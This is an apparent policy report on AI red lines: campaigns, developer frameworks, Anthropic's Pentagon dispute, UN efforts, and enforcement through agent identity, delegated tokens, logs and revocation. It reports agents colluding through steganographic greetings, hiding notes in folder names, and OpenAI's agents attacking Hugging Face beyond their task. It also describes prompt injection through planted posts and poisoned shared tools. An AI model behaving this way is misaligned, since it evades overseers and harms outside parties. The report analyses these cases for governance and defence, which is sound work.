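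The campaign endorses no specific red line. It gives examples, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats. This probably explains how so many people could sign, since someone who worries mostly about engineered viruses and someone who worries mostly about police cameras can support the same letter. The signatures therefore show wide support for having limits, but not how many people support any particular one.

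Since the launch, the organisers have held six workshops in five countries. They report that the same six areas came up independently each time:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control
- offensive hacking
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- children's safety

"Independently" is too strong, because the same organisers ran the workshops and people who accept an invitation to discuss AI red lines have usually read the existing proposals. The list also doesn't quite match the organisers' record of one of those meetings, the London session of the Athens Roundtable in December 2025. The Future Society, which helps to run the campaign, reported seven areas from that session. Participants treated manipulation and children's safety as one area, and added one for autonomous control of critical infrastructure and another for human rights and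 justice. The shorter list therefore leaves out most of the dignity limits that concern courts and public offices, perhaps because governments agree more easily on limits for weapons than on limits for their own officials.

The Athens report describes its red lines as ideas that gathered "notable support" but not full consensus. One that matters especially for connected agents would ban models that can communicate by steganography, which means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary. For example, two hotels' agents might agree to keep prices high by opening with "Good evening" instead of "Hello". An inspector who read every word on the approved channel would see only an ordinary greeting. The participants discussed banning the capability, but almost any capable language model can probably follow a simple code, so a literal ban might cover all of them. A ban on the behaviour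 would be narrower but harder to check.

The other would let AI systems recommend actions to the operators of power grids, water systems and large financial services but never carry them out without a person involved. This is stricter than anything in the Beijing statement. The participants expected some governments to resist it, because countries that are slow to automate their infrastructure may be at a disadvantage.

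Most of the experts in London thought a world treaty was too ambitious for now. They preferred to start with limits in government purchasing contracts, financing terms and industry-specific rules, and with model laws that each country could adapt. This would give the limits some force sooner, but it would also give governments a large role as customers, and customers may want fewer limits than the public does.

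### Limits that developers write for themselves

Developers come closest to having both the knowledge and the control needed to set limits. They publish their limits in several kinds of document. Usage policies and contracts restrict what customers may do with a model. For example, Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. Published principles, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, describe how a model should behave regardless of who is asking. Safety frameworks, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, set capability thresholds.

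Suppose a hotel owner wants to use the hotel's agent to secretly track guests. The usage policy lets the developer close the owner's account if the developer finds out. The published principles guide the training that should make the agent refuse. The safety framework will probably have no effect, because tracking hotel guests does not take a dangerous level of ability.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Needs a Ten Commandments* (2026), L. Rafael Reif, a former president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that such documents are too long for the public to use. If people don't know what an agent may do, they can't tell when it has done something forbidden. He suggests a few sentences that anyone could remember: humanity keeps ultimate authority over AI, and AI must not evade human oversight, deceive, cause harm or exploit the vulnerable. He says developers already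 train most of these rules into their models.

A short list would help the public complain, but it would not help a tester much. A tester couldn't use "Do not cause harm" to judge an AI travel agent that cancels a sick traveller's room and costs the hotel a night's income. Reif leaves collaboration between AI systems off the list because people object to it only in some cases. He would let the human supervisor responsible for the AI decide. That fits a register of approved channels, which also names a responsible person. But when two companies' agents interact, there are two supervisors. And in the Hugging Face incident, the leaders who handled an outage didn't know their agents had a message board.

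Moonshot, a Chinese developer, built a limit into Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, by removing cyberattack material from its training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the gain the new model would otherwise have made. Much of the remaining skill presumably comes from ordinary programming, which no developer wants to remove.

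Even so, this kind of limit suits Moonshot's way of publishing models. The company made the weights public on 4 November, so anyone can run the model on their own computers, where Moonshot cannot close an account or read a log. Every copy has the same gap in its knowledge. A determined hacker can train the downloaded model on the missing material, but the gap may slow down somebody with less skill or money.

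### What competition does to a promise

A developer can also rewrite its own limits. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop developing more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, whatever its rivals did. The company reasoned that if a careful developer stopped while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the world might end up less safe.

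To illustrate the argument with invented numbers, suppose the chance of a disaster is 10% if a careful developer and a careless one both rush, and 4% if both pause. If only the careful one pauses, the careless one takes the lead and the chance rises to 12%. A developer that cared only about safety would then refuse to pause alone but would still want both to pause. The disagreement is about the 12%. If a lone pause shamed the rival into caution or prompted a government to act, the figure might be 8%, and the careful developer should pause. Nobody has measured how a lone pause changes the risk, and a company that earns money by continuing has a reason to believe the higher number.

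On 18 November 2026 critics made that point in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. They called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reported that the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. By 24 November the Center had counted more than 1,000 signatures. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, is listed on the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* as an adviser to xAI, a competitor of Anthropic, though this doesn't answer the criticism.

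Anthropic's support for a collective slowdown fits its reasoning. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of leading laboratories signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to back international tools for slowing automated AI development if AI's abilities grew faster than people's ability to control them. EUalive's *UN rights chief* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. In a September essay, Dario Amodei argued that the industry should deliberately pace its progress, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed. A sceptic can reply that companies give up nothing by supporting a joint slowdown until one begins.

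The February change also creates a problem for a suggestion by participants in the Athens Roundtable that regulators begin by measuring whether companies keep to their own published frameworks. This would expose a company that broke its promise in secret, but a company that openly replaced the promise first would pass. To prevent that, the regulator would have to hold the company to an earlier version of its framework, and the regulator would then be setting the limit.

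### Anthropic and the US defence department

In the same month that Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause, it refused to drop two of its use limits for the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The department had a $200 million contract with Anthropic. The two sides dispute whether the government punished Anthropic for refusing or merely changed supplier.

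Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the appeal court's opinion. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but kept its bans on "lethal autonomous warfare" and the mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He met Amodei on 24 February and gave the company three days to accept similar wording. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

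On 3 March Hegseth determined that using Claude in the Pentagon's systems was a significant "supply chain risk". Three days later the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The label also lets the Pentagon bar the use of Claude for defence work outside its own offices (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The department's case starts with Anthropic's control over the model. Emil Michael, an under secretary, argued in a memorandum that the company could alter the model's weights and safeguards. He also cited an occasion when an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Press reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael doubted that Anthropic would keep its software running in such a situation.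 Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding.

The argument behind this is partly democratic. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can forbid a kind of weapon or cut off its funding, but nobody votes for Anthropic's executives. If they could decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out, a private company would have a veto over public policy. An officer in the middle of an operation also needs to know that the software will work.

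Anthropic replies that it stated its restrictions openly in the contract and has no "back door or remote 'kill switch'". It argues that a company may decline to sell its product for certain purposes, and that a government that dislikes the terms can buy elsewhere. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports its warning that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

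On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the department. A 2018 law on the security of government purchases covers the risk that any person might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, and the majority held that manipulation requires no bad motive. They accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions". They also dismissed the point about the kill switch, because the department will need new versions of Claude and Anthropic shapes how each one behaves through training. On free speech, they found that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company campaigns for AI regulation.

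Judge Henderson dissented. The same law lists "sabotage" and maliciously adding unwanted functions, so she took "manipulate" to mean something deceptive and subversive, which would exclude honest contract terms. She added that whichever company replaces Anthropic will face the same choice between accepting the secretary's demands and being officially declared a security threat.

Her reading seems better for anyone who wants developers to build limits into their models. Every behaviour limit is a design choice that stops a model from doing something a customer might want. If a lawful refusal can count as manipulation, a developer that sells to the military has a strong reason to leave such limits out. The majority answers that the law concerns only what the government buys, and that Anthropic can still sell to everyone else on its own terms.

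Anthropic won a parallel case on 27 August, when a federal judge in California set aside a separate designation made under another law. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she called it "unlawful retaliation" and found no meaningful threat to national security in the company's products. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with her conclusions under that law, but the 2018 law is broader.

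The Washington ruling therefore remains in force while Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case. In its petition of 13 October, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse wrote on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to hear the case, because it had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

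Neither court has decided whether the two limits are good ones. A contract for "any lawful use" is only as strict as the law, and no binding treaty requires a person to approve each lethal attack. Anthropic's own limit on surveillance also has a gap, because it protects only Americans.

The company kept its limits and lost the department as a customer, but the department can still look for a supplier that sets fewer limits. More than 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed an open letter urging their own firms to uphold the same limits. If every capable supplier did so, the limits would bind the American military in practice. A few companies would then have decided a question of defence policy that belongs to Congress, even if some people welcomed the result.

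Congress could settle it by passing a law. In March, The Elders (2026), a group of former national leaders, declared with AI experts and Nobel laureates that governments have the power to manage AI and a duty to protect their citizens. An elected legislature has a better claim than a company to set limits, but the same government may be buying the system. The experts at the Athens Roundtable expected governments to cite national security to avoid limits on their own use, and to present superficial human oversight as enough.

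### What the United Nations can do

In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, used his opening speech to the Human Rights Council in Geneva to call for, at a minimum, agreed red lines among the countries that host AI and those in its supply chains (Türk, 2026, *HRC63*). He also wanted independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry. Including the supply chain would bring in countries that have no leading AI laboratory but make equipment the laboratories need.

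Raja (2026), in *UN*, reports that Türk warned of an "existential risk to humanity" and asked for "cast-iron guarantees". He did not explain the risk in the speech. A spokeswoman pointed to the Hugging Face incident as a sign that AI abilities were advancing faster than safeguards, according to The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’*. In the speech, Türk also supported an urgent ban on weapons that can kill without human involvement, after reports that fully autonomous Russian drones had killed three Ukrainians in August.

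A week later he wrote to governments and companies with more specific requests, which EUalive summarises. He asked companies to tell one another which ways of monitoring models work and what they have learned from safety incidents. He also asked them to check their effects on human rights by a common standard, with independent monitoring inside each company. As an immediate precaution, he wanted them to limit the use of AI to build its successors until research has made this safe. Türk called rules that companies and governments write together an "urgently needed first step" but "nowhere near sufficient" on their own.

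For connected agents, sharing lessons from incidents may be the most useful of these requests. An agent that learns to hide notes in folder names at one company could do the same at another, and the second company would know to look if the first had shared what it found. The request to limit self-improvement doesn't say how much is too much, so it isn't yet a red line. Türk speaks with the authority of human rights treaties that many governments have accepted, but he cannot order a company to do anything.

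The UN's scientific panel has more technical knowledge but even less freedom to make recommendations. The United Nations says the General Assembly created the panel by consensus in August 2025 to assess the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The panel publishes an annual report and can also issue briefs on particular concerns. It cannot set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. Its mandate also excludes military uses, so it could not advise on the limit on autonomous warfare that Anthropic and the Pentagon are disputing.

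The Global Call's organisers had hoped that the panel would publish a brief on technically clear and verifiable red lines. The panel could still do part of this within its mandate. For example, it could report how reliably existing monitors detect messages between agents, and leave governments to decide whether to forbid such messages. It would have to be careful, because both of its chairs, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, signed the Global Call. Although members serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, a government that dislikes red lines could use those signatures to dismiss an inconvenient finding.

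Governments discuss the panel's work at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum open to every UN member. At its first session in July 2026, António Guterres asked for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods to evaluate and verify their risks, the United Nations reports. The Dialogue has no power to regulate or enforce. It will not meet again until May 2027, about ten months after the first session, while OpenAI's agents went from the first stray note to the attack on Hugging Face in about two months.

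### Whether a few would decide for everyone

Türk complained that "a handful of men" have almost unlimited power over AI. Red lines could hand some of that power to another small group, made up of well-known scientists and officials from rich countries. The Global Call's workshops took place in the United States, Britain, Singapore, India and France. The campaign names the EU and seven national governments among those represented, but the seven include no African government, nor those of the United States or China.

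Reif's proposal is open to the same objection. He wants all the nations now developing AI models to agree on the moral floor. Suppose a hotel in Nairobi uses an agent from a Californian company, and a traveller's agent runs on a Chinese model. A rule on which personal details the two agents may exchange affects the hotel's staff and guests, but under Reif's plan Kenya might have no vote on it. Countries that only use AI could also be harmed by a rule they didn't help make. The Athens participants warned that developers might withdraw their services from places with strict limits, and a country with a small market has little power to stop them.

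One reply is that a few people already decide, since companies in the United States and China choose what their agents may do everywhere unless governments agree on limits. In UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, argued that AI is "too consequential to be shaped by a few". This is a good argument against leaving the choice to companies, but it doesn't show that a campaign or a club of rich states has a better right to make it.

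The Global Call's organisers also argue that red lines are the lowest common denominator, because even rivals want to avoid a disaster that would cross their borders. This argument is stronger for some limits than for others. Hardly anyone has a legitimate interest in an agent that helps to make a plague, so a small group can write that ban without taking much away from the people it left out. People disagree much more about police cameras, children's access to chatbots and how far officials may rely on machines. Limits on these need broader consent, including from the people who would live under them.

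Another answer is to involve people from more countries. More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied to join the UN panel, and no nationality may hold more than two of its 40 seats. The Global Call's supporters include organisations from Bangladesh, Nepal and the Gambia. Wider participation brings in knowledge that experts in California may lack, such as what happens when an agent is used with a receptionist who speaks none of the languages it was tested in. But joining the panel does not give people a vote on limits, because the panel has no rules to vote on.

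Some of the Athens participants doubted the UN's processes, which give every government a vote, because undemocratic states might block or weaken a red line. These states' governments have a poor claim to speak for their people, but they control what companies in their territory do. An agreement without them would not cover those companies' agents, which could still deal with agents from everywhere else.

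The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already comes close to having the knowledge, right and power to set limits in its field. Its authority comes from a treaty, and it has overseen the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes. In March 2026 it began listing ways people might misuse AI to make chemical weapons. But it built its methods around chemicals that inspectors can find and weigh, and an AI agent leaves no such chemicals behind when it explains how to make a nerve gas.

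## Enforcing limits at the points where agents connect

An AI agent can do very little without connecting to another computer. To book a hotel room it has to reach the reservation system, and to pay for the room it has to reach a bank. Either system can refuse the request. A limit built into the connection therefore applies to every agent that uses it, whoever made the agent and however its developer trained it. The agent doesn't have to agree with the limit, which matters because many of OpenAI's agents knew that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and carried on.

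*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of such controls. Australia's industry department commissioned the paper from Gradient Institute, a research organisation, and published it in August. It isn't government policy and recommends no laws.

### How much the two sides have agreed

Reid and colleagues sort agent systems into three tiers by the minimum rules that bind any two agents in the system. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent and can change or stop any of them. Under federated governance, several organisations accept common rules, as sellers do on an online marketplace. Each seller controls its own agents, and the marketplace controls what passes between them. In an open environment, agents meet on public infrastructure with no common authority, so a company has to treat every outside agent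 as possibly hostile.

A company can change tier without noticing. Suppose a hotel builds a booking assistant for human guests. Once a guest sends an AI agent to talk to the assistant, the system contains two agents, and the hotel governs only one.

The available controls, and who can apply them, depend on the tier. Reid and colleagues list the controls and leave each organisation to choose among them. When they consulted businesses in mid-2026, they found that few deliberately connect agents to one another. Much of their evidence on the second and third tiers therefore comes from simulations, security demonstrations and comparisons with human markets.

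### A purchase of up to €200

Suppose a traveller tells her travel agent to book one night in Lisbon for up to €200 in total. The travel agent sets aside €20 for the airport bus and asks a booking agent run by the same travel company to find a room. The booking agent finds one for €150 and asks a payment agent at another company to pay the hotel.

| Link | What the second party may do | What goes in the log | Who can cut the link |
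|---|---|---|---|
| Traveller to travel agent | Spend up to €200 on this trip before midnight | The traveller's approval, the amount and the expiry time | The traveller or the travel company |
| Travel agent to booking agent | Spend up to €180 on the room | Both agents' identifiers, the lower limit and a reference to the traveller's approval | The traveller or the travel company |
| Booking agent to payment agent | Pay one named hotel €150, once, within ten minutes | The request, the decision, the time and a transaction number, in both companies' records | The traveller, either company or the traveller's bank |

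The first two agents are under singular governance. The link to the payment agent is federated if the two companies have a contract, and open if they don't.

### An identity that somebody answers for

Every agent in the chain needs an identifier that leads to a responsible person or firm. Reid and colleagues want a separate identifier for each running copy of an agent, because a travel company may run thousands of copies of its booking agent and needs to know which copy made a mistake. They also advise against shared logins. If every copy used one company account, the payment company could see that the travel company had ordered a €150 payment, but might not be able to tell for which traveller.

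Any program can claim an identifier. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can prove that its identifier is its own. The paper is a draft written for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Each agent has a credential containing its identifier and a public key. The software around the agent signs each request with the matching private key, and the payment company checks the signature against the public key. Someone who copied only the credential couldn't produce a valid signature. The signed proof also names its intended recipient, carries a unique number and expires quickly, so nobody can send the same €150 request twice and collect €300.

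Kasselman and colleagues insist that the language model must never have access to the credentials. A cleverly worded message might get a model to reveal any credentials it can access.

If the payment company skips the identity check, any program could pose as the booking agent and order a payment. The request would then appear in the payment company's records but not in the travel company's, and the travel company could truthfully deny sending it. A valid credential lets the payment company identify who is accountable for an agent's actions, but it doesn't show that the agent will behave well.

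### Permissions that can only shrink

Reid and colleagues recommend that each agent pass on only the part of its authority that the next agent needs. In the example, the spending limit falls from €200 to €180 and then to €150. The booking agent can't authorise a payment of €190 because its limit is below that.

In the IETF draft, a permission is a token, a piece of data that a server issues and other systems can check. A company can exchange a broad token for one that is valid only for a single transaction of a fixed amount. Changing the amount from €150 to €180 would make the new token useless. To deal with another company, the agent exchanges its token for a grant, which the first company can refuse to give. The agent then presents the grant to the other company's server, which can issue its own token or refuse.

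The travel company's server has to keep a running total, because permissions that are each smaller than an agent's limit can exceed it together. If the booking agent, with a limit of €180, gave two payment agents €150 each, they could spend €300. If L is an agent's limit, S is what it has spent and G is the sum of the unused permissions it has handed out, the server should issue a new permission of size g only if S + G + g ≤ L. After the first €150 permission, the booking agent has €30 left to pass on. If the first payment fails and the permission expires, the €150 becomes available again.

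The server also has to check the limit at the right time. Reid and colleagues describe a company that authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on computer hardware. During the negotiation, which lasts several days, somebody realises the figure should have been $10,000 and corrects it. But the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. The company can't undo the purchase by itself and has to use the marketplace's dispute process. A check immediately before the agent committed to the deal would have prevented this.

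Two companies can also apply the same limit differently. In another of the Australian examples, a buyer's agent orders 18 units of coffee for "03-07-2026". The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier understands 18 crates on 3 July. In Lisbon, the travel company's €150 might include the city's tourist tax while the payment company's does not. Both companies could then keep to the limit as they understood it, and the traveller would still pay too much. The companies need a contract that defines the terms, because a signature can't show that both sides mean the same thing by "price".

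Some actions should wait for a person's approval. Kasselman and colleagues say that the server that issues permissions must record this approval, and that a click on the agent's own screen isn't enough. The same mechanism could enforce the dignity limit on refused benefit claims. The benefits office's mailing system would send a refusal only if it came with a token that a named official had approved. This would stop an agent from refusing claims on its own, although it couldn't ensure that the official read the file.

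Personal data needs a different control because nobody can take it back once it has been shared. Reid and colleagues suggest letting agents work with placeholders. The booking agent would handle a field marked "passport number", and separate software would insert the real number only in messages to recipients entitled to it. The booking agent couldn't reveal the number, but the travel company would still have no control over what the hotel did with it.

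### Records on both sides

Suppose the traveller finds that she has paid €190. The travel company's log ends where the payment company's begins, so an investigator has to join the two. If the logs can't be joined, the result is what Reid and colleagues call a broken attribution chain. They propose that the companies share an identity system, sign the records of what their own agents did and keep a common log that shows any later changes. A signature doesn't prove that a record is true, but it does stop a company from changing the record after a complaint arrives.

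Under the IETF draft, each record must include the agent, the person or system it acts for, the resource it wants, the action, the decision, the time and a transaction number. Records must also include any risk assessment that affected the decision, and any withdrawal of access with the reason for it. In a dispute between companies, the transaction number may be the most useful item because it lets the investigator match entries in the two companies' logs.

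If the payment company keeps no record, the travel company can show that it asked for a payment of €150 but not why €190 left the account. If the travel company doesn't record the traveller's approval, the payment company can show that it followed an instruction, but nobody can show that the traveller wanted the room. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at Alibaba, Cisco and the identity company Okta, addresses this second gap by combining evidence of a user's consent with delegation over several steps.

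Even with complete records, investigators may not be able to identify one culprit. Reid and colleagues point out that harm can result from many actions that were each reasonable, and investigators can then attribute it only to the group. Mohanty (2026) adds in *Governing AI Agents* that there is no settled way to divide liability along the chain.

### Withdrawing access

Suppose the traveller cancels at 3 p.m. and the travel company immediately withdraws the booking agent's permission. The payment agent may still pay the hotel at 3.05 if nobody has told the payment company that the permission has ended. Kasselman and colleagues want systems to subscribe to notices of changes in permissions and to stop using old ones without undue delay.

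Short expiry times protect the traveller if a withdrawal notice gets lost. A ten-minute permission can outlast its withdrawal by at most ten minutes, while a day-long one could leave the agent free to spend until the next afternoon. But an agent that works around the clock would have to renew a ten-minute credential 144 times a day. Kasselman and colleagues treat automatic renewal as routine and say it can replace explicit withdrawal. Reid and colleagues think quick expiry works poorly for long-running agents when no central provider stays in contact with everyone who might check a credential. The disagreement is mostly about the setting, since renewal is easy between two companies that already trust the same server and much harder between strangers.

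Withdrawal also has to reach every agent further down the chain. If the travel company stops the travel agent but forgets the booking agent, the booking agent could still buy a room for a cancelled trip. Reid and colleagues recommend that a shutdown pass automatically to every agent that the stopped agent launched. Time limits would stop any agent that missed the signal, and a cap on the number of agents would limit the damage. Reid and colleagues also suggest a cooling-off period before a purchase becomes final, to give a person time to object. A hotel can easily release a room, but a cooling-off period doesn't help if the agent has already sent the passport number.

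### Failures that no single organisation can reach

Agents could still do harm together even if every link in the chain worked properly. Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations that adopted automatic pricing software, which was not based on language models. In local markets with two or three competitors, profit margins rose by about 36%. The programs could not message one another, so a limit on unsanctioned communication would not have helped drivers. But the programs could all track the same prices, and a program may stop cutting its price if competitors match every cut.

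The operator of an online marketplace could look for matching price rises and suspend the agents involved. A single seller sees too little of the market to do this, and a seller that profits from the higher prices has little reason to look. In an open environment, there may be no operator who can see all the sellers.

Shared tools create another weakness. Suppose thousands of agents use the same public currency converter, and an attacker alters it so that its answers carry hidden instructions. The instructions could reach dozens of companies that have never dealt with one another, including some that tested their agents thoroughly. The tool's publisher can sign each release so that agents can detect a forgery, and the directory that lists the tool can remove it. But no organisation can make every directory remove it at once. Reid and colleagues say it's also unclear what legal protection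 an operator would have if it halted everybody's traffic to stop an attack.

They describe these as collective action problems that no company can solve alone, and say nobody has yet built the shared systems needed to solve them. They argue for building these systems soon, because adding them once large numbers of agents depend on the existing arrangements could be very expensive or impossible.

### What the standards bodies have done

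Some of the parts are already in use. The Model Context Protocol relies on OAuth, the standard that lets one website use somebody's account on another without learning the password. The IETF draft by Kasselman and colleagues also reuses OAuth, on the reasoning that separate inventions would not work together. The draft has made modest progress. An IETF working group adopted it and by September 2026 had replaced it with a successor. Adoption means only that the group has agreed to work on the text, and nobody is obliged to follow it.

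The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on guidance for businesses. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards apply to agents. The project would focus on agents inside an organisation and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for later. It would cover the link between the travel agent and the booking agent, but perhaps not the link to the payment company, where it is easiest to lose track of who is responsible.

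In September, NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse. According to *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026), they cover how government agencies and cloud providers should issue, check and revoke tokens. In October, NIST published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). The American government itself had no unified system across agencies for establishing an AI agent's identity, intelligence official Doug Cossa said in *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026).

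The Linux Foundation hosts both MCP and A2A, but it doesn't decide who may run an agent. Komaitis and Chowdhury argue that the separate standards projects are together building an "authority layer" for the internet. They want a common principle of verifiable human delegation to connect the projects. Mohanty wants AI safety institutes to lead the work on identification through an open process.

The largest gap is the lack of an issuer that strangers would trust. Reid and colleagues compare the issuer they have in mind to Let's Encrypt, a free automated service that gives websites the certificates they need for encrypted connections. Nothing similar exists for agents, and Reid and colleagues suggest that a standards body with government funding might be best placed to set it up. The comparison probably understates the difficulty, because Let's Encrypt checks that an applicant controls a web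 address, which a computer can do in seconds. Establishing which person or firm is responsible for an agent is slower and costs more.

### Who could act as gatekeeper

Until such an issuer exists, enforcement depends on companies that agents already have to pass through.

**Payment networks** have the most leverage over the €200 purchase. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which started in Australia in January 2026, lets some cardholders authorise an agent to buy things for them. The shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank can each see that an agent made the purchase. Visa and Stripe launched similar services over the same period, according to Reid and colleagues. A bank that knew the traveller's limit could refuse a payment of €201 whatever the agents had agreed. But it could not stop an agent from copying a guest list, because no payment is involved.

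**Websites** can refuse agents that don't identify themselves. An emerging method called Web Bot Auth lets an agent present its identity when it requests a page. A hotel, for example, knows its own reservation system and can set precise rules, such as one booking per traveller. But it can't force an agent to declare itself, and Reid and colleagues say the puzzles websites use to tell people from programs are becoming less effective.

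**Cloud providers** can stop an agent completely by shutting down the computers it runs on, and they can cap how many copies a customer starts. Their suppliers may offer similar controls. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that Nvidia's new platform controls agents' identity, authority and access as they run, with optional monitoring in the hardware. But a cloud provider usually can't tell whether the traveller allowed €200 or €2,000, so it is better suited to stopping an attack than to checking a purchase.

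**App stores** can reject or remove an agent's app. The companies that run the main stores also make the phones' operating systems, so they can decide whether an app may read the screen. Mohanty calls this a fundamentally new kind of access, because an agent that sees and operates the whole screen may override the permissions a user set for a particular app. Removing an app doesn't affect an agent that runs on a server and works through the web.

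All four could use a safety rule to keep out competitors. Suppose a booking website sells its own AI travel agent and accepts identity credentials only from its own subsidiary. Every other travel agent would fail the identity check, and the website could call this security. Reid and colleagues warn of lock-in to one supplier's identity system, and note that a commercial operator has no incentive to issue identities to agents it doesn't control. Several engineers who wrote the IETF draft work for companies that sell cloud or identity services. That is a reason to include customers and smaller competitors in the drafting, though it doesn't make the engineers' proposals wrong. A gatekeeper should at least have to accept any credential that meets a published standard, and give a reason when it refuses one.

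Tracking is harder to prevent because the records that make the chain accountable also show where the traveller slept and what she paid. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that tokens reveal only what each recipient needs, and that logs store a reference to a token instead of the whole token. Cryptographic methods can also let an agent prove its user has enough money without revealing the balance.

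Accountability still conflicts with privacy. Reid and colleagues propose that each person have only one root credential, so that nobody can pose as many people, and also list reputation systems as a control. Together, these would give the traveller's agent a score that followed her everywhere, which is very close to the social scoring that a dignity limit would forbid. One compromise is to give the agent a different identifier at each company and let only the issuer link them, for a specific investigation. The issuer would then hold a very sensitive list and would need supervision.

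### Where these controls fail

Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. If somebody runs an agent on one at home, the model's developer can't switch it off, no cloud provider is involved and no company has issued the agent an identity. A hotel can still turn the agent away, and a bank can still refuse the payment. Connection controls protect the systems that use them, but they can't stop the agent from running or from dealing with systems that don't have them.

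Some networks admit unidentified agents. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had more than 1.5 million of them, but security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind them, or one person for every 88 agents. Two other researchers counted 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents to follow. Planted instructions can also affect companies that check identities carefully. If the travel company's identified agent reads hotel tips on such a network, it could bring back somebody else's instructions. Reid and colleagues suggest having a separate agent, with no permission to act, read and rephrase outside text first. That should reduce the risk, but the company's agent still has to use information from strangers, and some of it will be wrong.

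Records are useless if nobody reads them. Suppose the payment company handles 10,000 agent purchases a day and flags 1% for review. One employee who spends five minutes on each of the 100 cases needs more than eight hours. If purchases grow tenfold and the company hires nobody, that employee will have about 30 seconds per case. Reid and colleagues warn that tired reviewers approve by reflex and may eventually lose the skill to judge the system's output. They recommend capping reviewers' workload and slowing or pausing agents when the queue exceeds the cap.

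They also suggest slipping known errors into the queue to see whether reviewers catch them. If the company planted 20 improper payments and its reviewers stopped 12, it would know that they miss roughly two in five such errors. The reviewers also need the power to stop an agent or withdraw its access.

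## Holding competing developers to the same limits: law, outside investigation and liability

Controls at the points of connection protect only the systems that use them. Competition can discourage developers from building limits into the agents themselves, because a company that keeps to a costly limit can lose business to one that ignores it.

Suppose two companies sell AI travel agents and each would otherwise earn €10 million a year. Limiting the agents to approved channels costs each company €2 million in testing and monitoring. A company that ignores the limit saves that money but loses €4 million a year to break-ins and refunds. If only one company keeps the limit, the other undercuts it and takes €3 million of its profit.

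| A company's yearly profit | Rival keeps the limit | Rival ignores the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Company keeps the limit | €8 million | €5 million |
| Company ignores the limit | €9 million | €6 million |

Whatever its rival does, each company earns €1 million more by ignoring the limit. But if both ignore it, each earns €2 million less than if both had kept it. A law can make keeping the limit more profitable if the average penalty for ignoring it is more than €1 million a year. With a €35 million fine, the yearly chance of getting caught has to be about 3%. If the chance is only 1%, the average penalty is €350,000 a year and both companies will still ignore the limit.

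Some limits may bring developers enough business to cover their cost. A supporter quoted in the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps. Lieu and Moran introduce bill to require kill switch* argues that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will win customers that competitors can't. This is plausible when a failure would hurt the customer, such as a bank, but less so when the harm falls on outsiders, as it did on Hugging Face.

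### What Article 5 of the AI Act forbids

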